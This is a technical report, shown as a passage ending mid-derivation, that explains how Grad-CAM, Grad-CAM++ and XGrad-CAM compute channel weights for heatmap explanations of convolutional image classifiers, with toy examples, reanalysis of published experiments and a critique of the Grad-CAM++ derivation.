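# How Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM weight feature-map channels

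## What is a class activation map, and what does a channel weight do?

Grad-CAM (2016), Grad-CAM++ (2017) and XGrad-CAM (2020) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "barbell". Each method produces a heatmap to lay over the picture, bright where the picture counted in favour of the label. All three build on class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM and its descendants are now the dominant family of heatmap explanations, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), and they share nearly all of their steps. The three methods differ only in the formula for a number called the channel weight.

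### From picture to class score

The networks in this report are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, a widely used network with 3×3 filters. Each sum then goes through ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is called an activation.

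Applying one filter across the whole input produces a two-dimensional grid of activations called a feature map, or channel. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters and therefore 512 channels, each a 14×14 grid. $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, which is 196 here.

Training makes different filters respond to different visual patterns. High values in a feature map indicate that a feature is present, and low values indicate that it is absent (*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping*, 2025). The map also records roughly where in the picture the feature is. Heatmap methods usually use the last convolutional layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) justify this choice as a compromise, because deeper layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects,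 and the last convolutional layer is the deepest one that still keeps track of position.

The rest of the network turns the grids into one number per class, called the class score or logit and written $S^c$ for class $c$. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each $\exp(S^c)$ by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

The gradient $g^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score $S^c$ changes when the activation $A^k_{ij}$ changes slightly and every other activation in the layer stays fixed. If the gradient is 0.3, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.003. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every channel and position.

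### The weighted sum

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, write all the CAM methods as one equation:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

To compute a class activation map, each method multiplies every feature map by its channel weight $w_k$ and adds the results position by position. The methods differ in their formula for $w_k$. The remaining steps, which are more or less the same for every method, are to apply ReLU, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

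A toy case shows how much depends on the weights. Take a layer with only two channels, each 3×3. Suppose channel 1 responds to a dog in the top left of the picture and channel 2 to a cat in the bottom right:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table keeps $w_1$ at 1 and changes only $w_2$. Slashes separate the rows of each grid.

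| $w_1, w_2$ | Weighted sum | After ReLU and division by the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 / 2, 1.5, 1 / 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 / 0.5, 0.38, 0.25 / 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 4, 2, 0 / 2, 3, 4 / 0, 4, 8 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 / 0.25, 0.38, 0.5 / 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 1, −1 | 4, 2, 0 / 2, 0, −2 / 0, −2, −4 | 1, 0.5, 0 / 0.5, 0, 0 / 0, 0, 0 |

When $w_2$ is 0.5, the brightest cell is the dog's. When $w_2$ is 2, the brightest cell is in the opposite corner, although the picture, the network and both feature maps are unchanged. When $w_2$ is negative, the cat disappears. A weight can only strengthen, weaken or negate a whole feature map, so it cannot brighten one part of the map and dim another.

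The top-left cell's weighted sum is 4 in all three rows, but its final brightness falls from 1 to 0.5 when $w_2$ goes from 0.5 to 2, because we divide by a larger maximum. The colour of a spot on a finished heatmap therefore also depends on the values in other cells.

### ReLU, rescaling and enlargement

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to the sum to keep only the features that raise the class score. They argue that negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted other things and located objects less well. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) find the step puzzling because the usual rescaling discards negative values anyway.

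Whether the ReLU is redundant depends on how the map is rescaled. Mucsányi and colleagues list two methods in use. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, which makes an earlier ReLU redundant. The other, min-max rescaling, subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so an earlier ReLU does affect the result. If the last row of the toy table is rescaled this way without a ReLU, the smallest value, −4, becomes 0, the largest becomes 1, and every cell whose sum was zero becomes 0.5. Cells with no net evidence for the class would then appear at half intensity.

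Either way, rescaling removes the overall size of the weights, so only the proportions between channels affect the finished heatmap. Weights of 1 and 2 give the same picture as weights of 100 and 200, and two formulas for $w_k$ that differ only by a positive constant factor give identical heatmaps. Brightness therefore has no absolute meaning, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn that a single extreme value can compress the rest of the map until everything else looks equally important.

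Enlarging the map is the least reliable step. ResNet-50, another standard classifier, ends in 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells. Stretching such a map over a 224×224-pixel picture makes each cell cover a 32×32 block. The software fills in the values between cells by interpolation (Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation), so the smooth contours of a typical heatmap come from the interpolation and add no information.

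The part of the picture that influences a cell, called its receptive field, is often far larger in a deep network than the block beneath the cell. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore say that enlarging the map has no theoretical justification and may localise more sharply than the evidence supports. They add that the maps still perform fairly well in tests, and that the cases in which a map misses the decisive pixels entirely are rather artificial. They recommend taking the maps "with a grain of salt", which seems fair.

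A class activation map has one value per grid cell, so no choice of channel weights can make it show finer detail than the grid allows. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, found that this limit matters most for small targets such as brain tumours. Zhou and colleagues had already met the problem when they compared the classifier GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7×7, with a shortened version whose last grid is 14×14. The shortened network was the worse classifier, with a top-5 error of 13.2% against 11.3% (an answer counts as wrong if the true class is missing from the network's five best guesses). But it located objects better, with a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% against 49.3%, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the finer grid.

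### Where CAM gets its weights

A pooled network already contains channel weights in its final linear classifier. The last feature maps go through global average pooling, which replaces each grid with its mean, and the means go straight into the classifier. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced this design to reduce overfitting, not to produce heatmaps. Averaging has no parameters to train, so it cannot overfit the way a large dense layer can, where every output has a separate weight for every input. ResNet is also a pooled network.

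Let $v^c_k$ be the classifier's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ a constant, the bias. The class score is

$$S^c = b^c + \sum_k v^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Pooling seems to destroy all information about position, since the classifier receives only the means. But the whole expression is a sum of products, and the order of a finite sum is free. Add over channels first and over positions afterwards:

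$$S^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k v^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The inner bracket is the class activation map (CAM). It has one value per position and is the weighted sum from before with $w_k = v^c_k$. Apart from the bias, the class score is the average of this map, so each cell's value is exactly that position's share of the score. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because they found it had little or no effect on classification. They also leave out the factor $1/Z$, which makes the score the sum of the map instead of its mean, but rescaling removes this difference.

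In the toy layer, both feature maps have a mean of 1, so a class with classifier weights 1 and 0.5 and no bias scores 1.5. The weighted sum in the first row of the table adds up to 13.5 across 9 positions, so its mean is also 1.5.

The class with weights 1 and −1 has a score of 0, because the dog counts for it exactly as much as the cat counts against it. After ReLU and rescaling, its heatmap still has a spot of full brightness in the top left, just as the first class's does. Only the raw map accounts exactly for the score, so a reader can't tell from the finished heatmap whether the network strongly favours a class or scores it at zero.

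Mucsányi and colleagues point out that one can build the swap into the network by applying the linear classifier at each of the 49 positions of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer and then averaging the scores. The predictions stay the same, and the network produces a 7×7 map for each of its 1,000 classes before it averages.

### Why VGG-16 has no such weights

CAM's derivation requires that every position in a channel contribute to the class score with the same weight and that everything between the feature maps and the score be linear, and VGG-16 meets neither condition.

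The trained VGG-16 network has no single weight that links a channel to a class. After the last convolutional layer, it shrinks each channel's 14×14 grid to 7×7 by keeping the largest value in every 2×2 block. Three dense layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs, and a ReLU comes after each of the first two. The first dense layer connects each channel to the rest of the network through 49 × 4,096 = 200,704 weights, none of which is specific to a class. Without the two ReLUs, the three dense layers would collapse into a single linear layer, which would have a separate weight for each class at each of the 49 positions in a channel. With the ReLUs, even those weights vary from picture to picture, because each picture switches off a different set of the 8,192 units in the first two dense layers.

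To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues removed the layers after VGGnet's last convolutional layer. They added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, then average pooling and a linear classifier, and retrained the network on 1.3 million images. They did much the same to GoogLeNet and to AlexNet, an older classifier. They say accuracy fell by 1–2% in most cases, which fits the top-5 errors better than the top-1 errors, where only the network's first guess counts. VGGnet's top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% and GoogLeNet's from 31.9% to 35.0%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

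A map from the rebuilt network doesn't explain why the original VGG-16 labelled a picture as it did, which is arguably a bigger problem than the lost accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues also note that the pooled design does not fit some tasks, such as image captioning.

When a network has no classifier weights that can serve as channel weights, one option is to measure each channel's importance directly, by deleting it and recording how far the class score falls. This takes one forward pass per channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Gradients take far less computation because one backward pass supplies them all, and they exist for any network whose score is a differentiable function of its feature maps. However, the backward pass gives 196 gradients for each of VGG-16's last feature maps, while the weighted sum needs a single weight per map. *Soft-CAM* (2025) observes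 that gradient-based methods differ mainly in how they condense each map's gradients into that weight.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) weights each channel by the plain average of its gradients over all positions. Grad-CAM++ (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar et al., 2017) discards the negative gradients and gives each of the others its own coefficient, which was meant to improve results on images with several objects of the same class. XGrad-CAM (Fu et al., 2020) averages the gradients in proportion to the activation at each position. Fu and colleagues derived this rule from two conditions they thought any such map should meet.

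## Why does Grad-CAM average the gradients?

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a channel weight that anyone could compute for a trained network as it stands, dense layers included. They took the mean of the channel's gradients:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$$

The best argument for averaging the gradients is that it gives CAM's weights on networks that use global average pooling. The case for averaging is much weaker on networks that don't.

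### The algorithm

The network first classifies the picture, and the software keeps the feature maps of the chosen layer. The backward pass starts from the class scores, with a 1 for the class of interest and a 0 for every other class, and stops at the chosen layer. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it runs back through three dense layers and one pooling layer, without passing through any of the thirteen convolutional layers. Averaging the gradients within each channel gives 512 weights, one per channel, and the weighted sum, ReLU, rescaling and enlargement follow as before.

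Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it typically takes about a tenth of the computation of methods that classify many altered copies of the picture, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. The score can be any differentiable output, and they also made maps for the log-probability of a caption and for answers to questions about a picture. For classifiers they use the score before softmax, although *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) notes that some implementations use the probability after it.

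### The proof for pooled networks

A pooled network's class score is the bias plus the sum of the channel means, each multiplied by its classifier weight $v^c_k$. Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ therefore enters the score once, multiplied by $v^c_k / Z$, and its gradient is

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{v^c_k}{Z} \quad \text{for every } i, j$$

All $Z$ gradients in a channel are equal, so their average, which is Grad-CAM's weight, is also $v^c_k / Z$. This is CAM's weight divided by $Z$. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for every channel, so rescaling the heatmap removes it. In the toy layer with classifier weights 1 and 0.5, every gradient is 1/9 in the first channel and 1/18 in the second. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is a ninth of CAM's in every cell, and the two heatmaps are identical after rescaling.

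This proof gives no particular reason to use the average. When all the gradients in a channel are equal, their maximum, their median or any one of them would work just as well. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that HiResCAM also reduces to CAM on a pooled network, although it does no averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products over channels. On other networks, its maps can be quite different from Grad-CAM's.

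The gradients within a channel are equal because of the pooling, whatever layers come after it. If the score depends on a channel only through its mean, every activation in the channel has the same effect on the score. If several dense layers with ReLUs followed the pooling, CAM would no longer have weights to read off, but Grad-CAM could still compute weights, and averaging the gradients would still lose no information.

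*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the last layer of MobileNetV2, a small classifier. The study attributes this to the layer's small 7×7 grid. The reason is probably that the standard MobileNetV2 pools its last feature maps, so the two methods should agree there on a grid of any size.

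### What the average measures in other networks

Take one channel of VGG-16 and raise all 196 of its activations by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. To first order, the class score changes by

$$\Delta S^c \approx \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}\, \varepsilon = \varepsilon Z w_k$$

Grad-CAM's weight is $1/Z$ times the rate at which the score rises when every value in the channel increases by the same amount. In a pooled network with a linear classifier, this rate is constant for a shift of any size, but in VGG-16 it is constant only for shifts too small to switch any unit in the dense layers on or off.

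*There and Back Again* (2020) derives the same quantity by inserting a layer that adds a bias of zero to each channel, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient at each position is that position's contribution to the gradient of the channel's bias, so summing over the channel gives the full bias gradient, $Z w_k$.

Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature maps. A full linear approximation would keep all 196 gradients in a channel, while Grad-CAM keeps only their mean.

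An even shift is an odd change to make to a feature map. If a channel responds to dogs' ears, raising it evenly amounts to adding a faint trace of ears everywhere, including the sky. Positions where the channel is zero then count as much as the position where the ears are, even though someone who wants to know why the network predicted "dog" is asking about the ears actually in the picture.

### What the average discards

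The first channel of the toy layer has an activation of 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. Suppose a single dense layer follows, with a separate weight for each of the nine positions. The gradient at each position is then that weight, and the channel contributes exactly $\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$ to the score. The table gives four possible sets of gradients. Gradients not listed are zero.

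| Gradients | Average | Channel's contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at top left | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 at bottom right | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.3 at top left, 1.2 at bottom right | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 at top left, −0.9 at bottom right | 0 | 3.6 |

The first three rows have the same average, so Grad-CAM adds the same pattern to the heatmap each time, brightest at the top left. This is correct for the first row, but in the second the top-left activation has no effect on the score, and in the third it lowers the score. In the last row, the channel raises the score by 3.6, but Grad-CAM leaves it out.

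Averaging discards information about where in the channel the gradient is high and whether the channel is active there. If the gradients would strengthen the activation at one position and reverse its sign at another, the average gives both positions the same weight instead. As Draelos and Carin point out, the finished map can then highlight places the network did not use. They suspect the averaging step is a carry-over from the pooling in CAM.

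Fu and colleagues object that Selvaraju and colleagues never explain why the average of the gradients is the right weight. This seems correct. The proof for pooled networks doesn't justify the average, because many other rules pass the same test. The only other support in the Grad-CAM paper is an experiment that replaced the average with the maximum, and the difference was tiny (see the ablations below).

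### The final ReLU and evidence against a class

In a short workshop version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues say that the final ReLU is the only difference between Grad-CAM and CAM on networks where both apply. The ReLU sets cells with a negative weighted sum to zero, because the evidence there counts on balance against the class.

To show those cells instead, Selvaraju and colleagues negate the gradients:

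$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} -g^k_{ij}$$

Every weight changes sign, so every cell of the weighted sum does too. The ReLU now keeps exactly the cells it removed before. With weights of 1 and −1 in the toy layer, the ordinary map shows the dog's corner and the negated map shows the cat's. The centre cell is blank in both maps because both channels are active there and cancel, so it looks the same as a cell where nothing is present.

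Selvaraju and colleagues call the negated maps counterfactual explanations and illustrate them with a picture of a cat and a dog. They say that removing whatever is in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. The weights are weak support for this claim, because each one measures the effect of a small change spread evenly over a whole channel, while removing an object is a large change in one place.

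### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on the ImageNet validation set. They took an off-the-shelf VGG-16, made a Grad-CAM map for each predicted class, kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counts as correct only if the label is right and the box overlaps the true one well enough. In the table, "pixel gradients" means a heatmap of the score's gradient with respect to the input image, and c-MWP is another method based on backpropagation.

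| Method | Network | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | original VGG-16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| CAM | rebuilt and retrained VGG-16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Pixel gradients | original VGG-16 | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| c-MWP | original VGG-16 | 30.38% | 70.92% | 63.04% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the two methods that used the same network. Its top-1 error was 0.69 points lower than CAM's, but its top-5 error was 1.27 points higher.

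A wrong label counts as a localisation error however good the box is, so the comparison with CAM measures both classification and localisation. CAM's rebuilt network mislabelled about three percentage points more images. Among images with the right top-1 label, Grad-CAM's box was correct for 62.5% (43.49 out of 69.62) and CAM's for 64.3% (42.80 out of 66.60). The same calculation for top-5 gives 60.1% and 62.5%. CAM's boxes were therefore more accurate, and Grad-CAM's narrow top-1 lead came from its better classifier.

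That doesn't show that CAM's weights are better, either. The rebuilt network had an extra convolutional layer and further training, and Zhou and colleagues drew their boxes at 20% of the maximum, not 15%. They also measured the original VGGnet's top-1 classification error at 31.2%, 0.8 points above Selvaraju and colleagues' figure for VGG-16, and that gap is larger than Grad-CAM's lead. On AlexNet, Grad-CAM's localisation errors were 68.3% and 56.6%, while Zhou and colleagues had reported 67.19% and 52.16% for CAM on their simplest rebuilt AlexNet, despite its much worse classification.

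The GoogLeNet results that Selvaraju and colleagues list for CAM and Grad-CAM probably restate the proof rather than report a new measurement. GoogLeNet seems to offer the cleanest comparison because it already pools its last feature maps and needs no rebuilding. However, the listed errors are the same for both methods, 60.09% and 49.34%, and Zhou and colleagues had already published those figures for CAM with a different box threshold. A new measurement is unlikely to have matched them to the second decimal.

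The choice of threshold matters a good deal in this kind of test. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a later critique, gave each method it compared the same amount of validation data and its own best threshold. CAM still outperformed the newer localisation methods on ImageNet, and the critique argues that the heatmaps themselves had not improved much over the years.

In the second test, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how faithful heatmaps were to the network by comparing them with occlusion maps, which show how much the class score changes when each patch of the picture is masked in turn. They used 2,510 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the positions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, c-MWP 0.220 and CAM 0.208.

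CAM again needed its own network, so comparing 0.254 with 0.208 doesn't isolate the effect of the channel weights. All of these correlations are low, perhaps partly because of the occlusion maps, which vary with patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

Grad-CAM also did well in the "pointing game", which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the right object. In a version that also allowed for rejecting classes absent from the picture, it scored 70.58% against 60.30% for c-MWP. However, the network was GoogLeNet, and at its last layer Grad-CAM is the same as CAM. The human studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer map of pixel gradients. Workers correctly named which of two objects a map was meant to show 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM,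 against 44.44% with the finer map alone. This supports class discrimination for the two methods combined, but doesn't test Grad-CAM alone.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM still located the cat and the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it is also a weakness, because it means Grad-CAM can produce a convincing cat heatmap when the network assigns almost no probability to a cat.

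### The ablations

The appendix gives the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet when Selvaraju and colleagues changed one step of the method at a time. The baseline error is 59.65%, higher than the 56.51% above. An early version of the paper attributes the difference to using one crop of each image instead of ten.

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the average | 59.96% |
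| Absolute values of the gradients, then the average | 58.19% |
| No final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Guided ReLU in the backward pass | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution ReLU in the backward pass | 83.95% |

The second row is the most direct test of averaging. Taking the maximum instead raised the error by 0.31 points, or about 155 more of the 50,000 validation pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a maximum is less robust to noise than an average, which is plausible, but a gap this small is weak evidence for either rule.

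Taking absolute values beat the standard method by about 1.5 points. It makes every weight positive or zero, so a channel that counts strongly against the class brightens the map as if it counted in favour. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that the maps look a bit worse and that the test hardly measures class discrimination, since most ImageNet pictures contain only one class. Any method that finds the main object will do well on this test, so the same caution applies to Grad-CAM's own score.

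Removing the final ReLU worsened the result by 15.3 points. Selvaraju and colleagues again attribute this to other classes in the picture, but min-max rescaling is the more likely cause, because it lifts cells with no net evidence above the box's threshold of 15% of the maximum. Without rescaling, the box should cover nearly the same cells with or without the ReLU. In the toy layer with weights 1 and −1, three of the nine cells pass the threshold with the ReLU. Without the ReLU but with min-max rescaling, eight pass, and the box grows from one corner to the whole grid.

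The last two rows change how gradients pass back through the network's ReLUs. Normally a ReLU passes a gradient back only if its unit was active in the forward pass. The deconvolution rule instead passes back only positive gradients, whether or not the unit was active. Error rose to 83.95%, from which Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that negative gradients carry important information for telling classes apart. But the guided rule also blocks negative gradients, and it lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%. Unlike the deconvolution rule, it still requires the unit to have been active, so the deconvolution run's higher error probably came from passing gradients through inactive units. Neither run tests the change that Grad-CAM++ makes, which is to leave the backward pass alone and set to zero only the negative gradients that reach the feature maps.

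## How does Grad-CAM++ weight channels, and is its derivation sound?

Grad-CAM++ multiplies the positive gradients by coefficients called alphas. Their formula is short and takes almost no computation. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues wanted to fix a real problem, but the formula doesn't solve the equation they say it solves, and their derivation contains several errors.

### Three objects of different sizes

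When a picture contains several objects of the same class, they may activate different channels, and a large object will activate more positions than a small one. Averaging the gradients over the whole grid then favours the channel with the largest active area. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with three channels of 80 positions each. The activation and the gradient are both 1 where a channel has detected its object and 0 elsewhere, and the active areas cover 15, 4 and 2 positions.

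Grad-CAM divides the sum of each channel's gradients by 80, which gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If the objects don't overlap, the largest appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want all three to be equally bright, which requires equal weights.

That is a reasonable aim in this example, because every active position has the same gradient and activation, whichever object it belongs to. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives a value of 1 at all 21 active positions. Grad-CAM fails because it divides by the size of the grid rather than the size of the object. Dividing by the number of active positions would give every channel a weight of 1, and so would XGrad-CAM, because its average excludes positions where the activation is zero.

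The example depends on the gradient being zero wherever the channel is inactive. In a pooled network, the gradient is the same at every position, so three channels with equal classifier weights get equal Grad-CAM weights regardless of the size of their objects. The problem can arise in networks such as VGG-16, whose dense layers treat positions differently, but even there the gradient can be nonzero where the activation is zero.

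### From an assumed equation to a closed form

The derivation uses $Y^c$, a smooth function of the class score $S^c$ that Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose only near the end. They define the channel weight as

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

To find the alphas, they assume that multiplying each channel's summed activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the score:

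$$Y^c = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

This is CAM's equation for a pooled network, without the bias and with the factor $1/Z$ absorbed into the weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply it to networks in general. They substitute the definition of $w_k$ and leave out the ReLU for the rest of the derivation (the letters $a$ and $b$ also run over positions):

$$Y^c = \sum_k \left( \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} \right) \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

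Next, they differentiate both sides with respect to a single activation, $A^k_{ij}$. The right-hand side is a sum of products, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + \alpha^k_{ij} \frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}$$

The alpha for position $(i,j)$ is still mixed up with all the others in its channel. Differentiating once more with respect to the same activation removes the others:

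$$\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = 2\alpha^k_{ij} \frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \alpha^k_{ij} \frac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}$$

Now only one alpha remains, and solving for it gives the general formula:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3} \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

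Third derivatives of a deep network would be expensive to compute. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid them by choosing $Y^c = \exp(S^c)$ (they also derive a softmax version). In a ReLU network, the first three derivatives of $Y^c$ with respect to one activation are then $\exp(S^c)$ times $g$, $g^2$ and $g^3$. The exponential cancels from the fraction. Dividing top and bottom by $g^2$ leaves

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

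The published formula keeps the squares and cubes of the gradient, so it becomes 0/0 where the gradient is zero. Implementations set alpha to zero there, which doesn't affect the channel weight because alpha is multiplied by a zero gradient. The factor $\exp(S^c)$ in the channel weight is the same for every channel, so rescaling removes it and one can use $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$ directly. The method needs only one backward pass.

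In the example, the summed activations are 15, 4 and 2, so the alphas at active positions are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4.

| Active positions | Grad-CAM weight | Grad-CAM++ weight | Weight they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15/80 = 0.19 | 15/17 = 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 4/80 = 0.05 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/80 = 0.025 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1 |

The closed form makes the weights much more even, though not equal, so the largest object is now 1.8 times as bright as the smallest, down from 7.5 times.

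### The higher-order terms

Later papers often say that Grad-CAM++ improves on Grad-CAM by using higher-order derivatives. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, describes its mechanism in a summary table as "positive higher-order partial derivatives". *One Size Doesn't Fit All* also credits the method with "higher-order derivative terms". *MalariAI* (2026), which uses Grad-CAM++ on images of blood cells, refers to "second- and third-order gradient terms". The *MalariAI* paper also says that Grad-CAM gives too much importance to the position with the highest gradient, which cannot be right because Grad-CAM applies the same weight to every position in a channel.

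A true second derivative measures how the gradient changes as an activation changes. VGG-16 is a ReLU network, so the layers above its last feature maps are linear for any change too small to switch a ReLU on or off or to alter which value in a pooling block is the largest. Within that range the gradient is constant, so the second and third derivatives of $S^c$ are zero. They do not exist at the points where a unit switches.

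Putting $S^c$ itself into the general formula for alpha therefore gives 0/0 at every position. All the curvature comes from the exponential, which is the same function for every network and every image. Its second derivative contains the square of the network's gradient $g$, and its third contains the cube, so neither adds any information about the network beyond $g$.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) more accurately notes that replacing the second and third derivatives with squared and cubed gradients works only for an exponential score. The replacement also requires the network to be piecewise linear. With a smooth activation function, $S^c$ has nonzero second derivatives, which the closed form omits.

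### Testing the objections

The most thorough critique of the derivation is *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, by Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas. Their objections are sound, and some are more damaging than they suggest.

The assumed equation has too many unknowns to determine the alphas. For each class, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 × 196 = 100,352 alphas, and the equation places only one condition on them. Lerma and Lucas show that any set of numbers becomes a solution when multiplied by the right constant, unless the set makes the right-hand side add up to zero.

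Rescaling a heatmap removes any positive constant factor, so the assumed equation has essentially no effect on the finished map. Grad-CAM's weights normally satisfy the equation once they are multiplied by a constant, and so would random weights. Anything distinctive about the Grad-CAM++ alphas must therefore come from the two differentiations.

The derivation differentiates twice and treats the alphas as constants both times, but the resulting formula for the alphas contains the channel's summed activation, so they change whenever an activation does. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held constant, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$. A correct differentiation would include the derivative of $\alpha$, which makes the equation harder to solve.

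One can isolate this error with a layer that has a single channel and a single position. Let its activation be $x$ and the class score $gx$, with both $g$ and $x$ positive. The assumed equation is then

$$\exp(gx) = \alpha\, g \exp(gx)\, x$$

and its only solution is $\alpha = 1/(gx)$. The closed form gives $1/(2 + gx)$. When $g$ and $x$ are both 1, the correct alpha is 1 and the Grad-CAM++ alpha is 1/3. There is one unknown here and no other position to interact with, so treating alpha as a constant accounts for the whole discrepancy.

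Removing the 2 from the closed form would give the example's three channels exactly equal weights, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted, but it would also make the size of the gradients irrelevant. Each alpha would be inversely proportional to its gradient, so the channel weight would be the number of positions with a positive gradient divided by the summed activation. The 2, though unjustified, prevents a channel with gradients of 0.001 from counting as much as one with gradients of 1.

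**Missing cross-derivatives.** Even if the alphas were constant, differentiating the assumed equation would not give the line that Chattopadhyay and colleagues obtain. Because $Y^c$ is an exponential, changing one activation changes the gradient of $Y^c$ at every other position in every channel. Lerma and Lucas give the corrected line, which sums over all of these cross-derivatives. The original line keeps only the term for the activation's own position, one of 100,352 in VGG-16.

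With an exponential score, restoring the missing terms leaves nothing of the method. Dividing both sides of the assumed equation by $Y^c$ gives

$$1 = \sum_k \left( \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\, g^k_{ab} \right) \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

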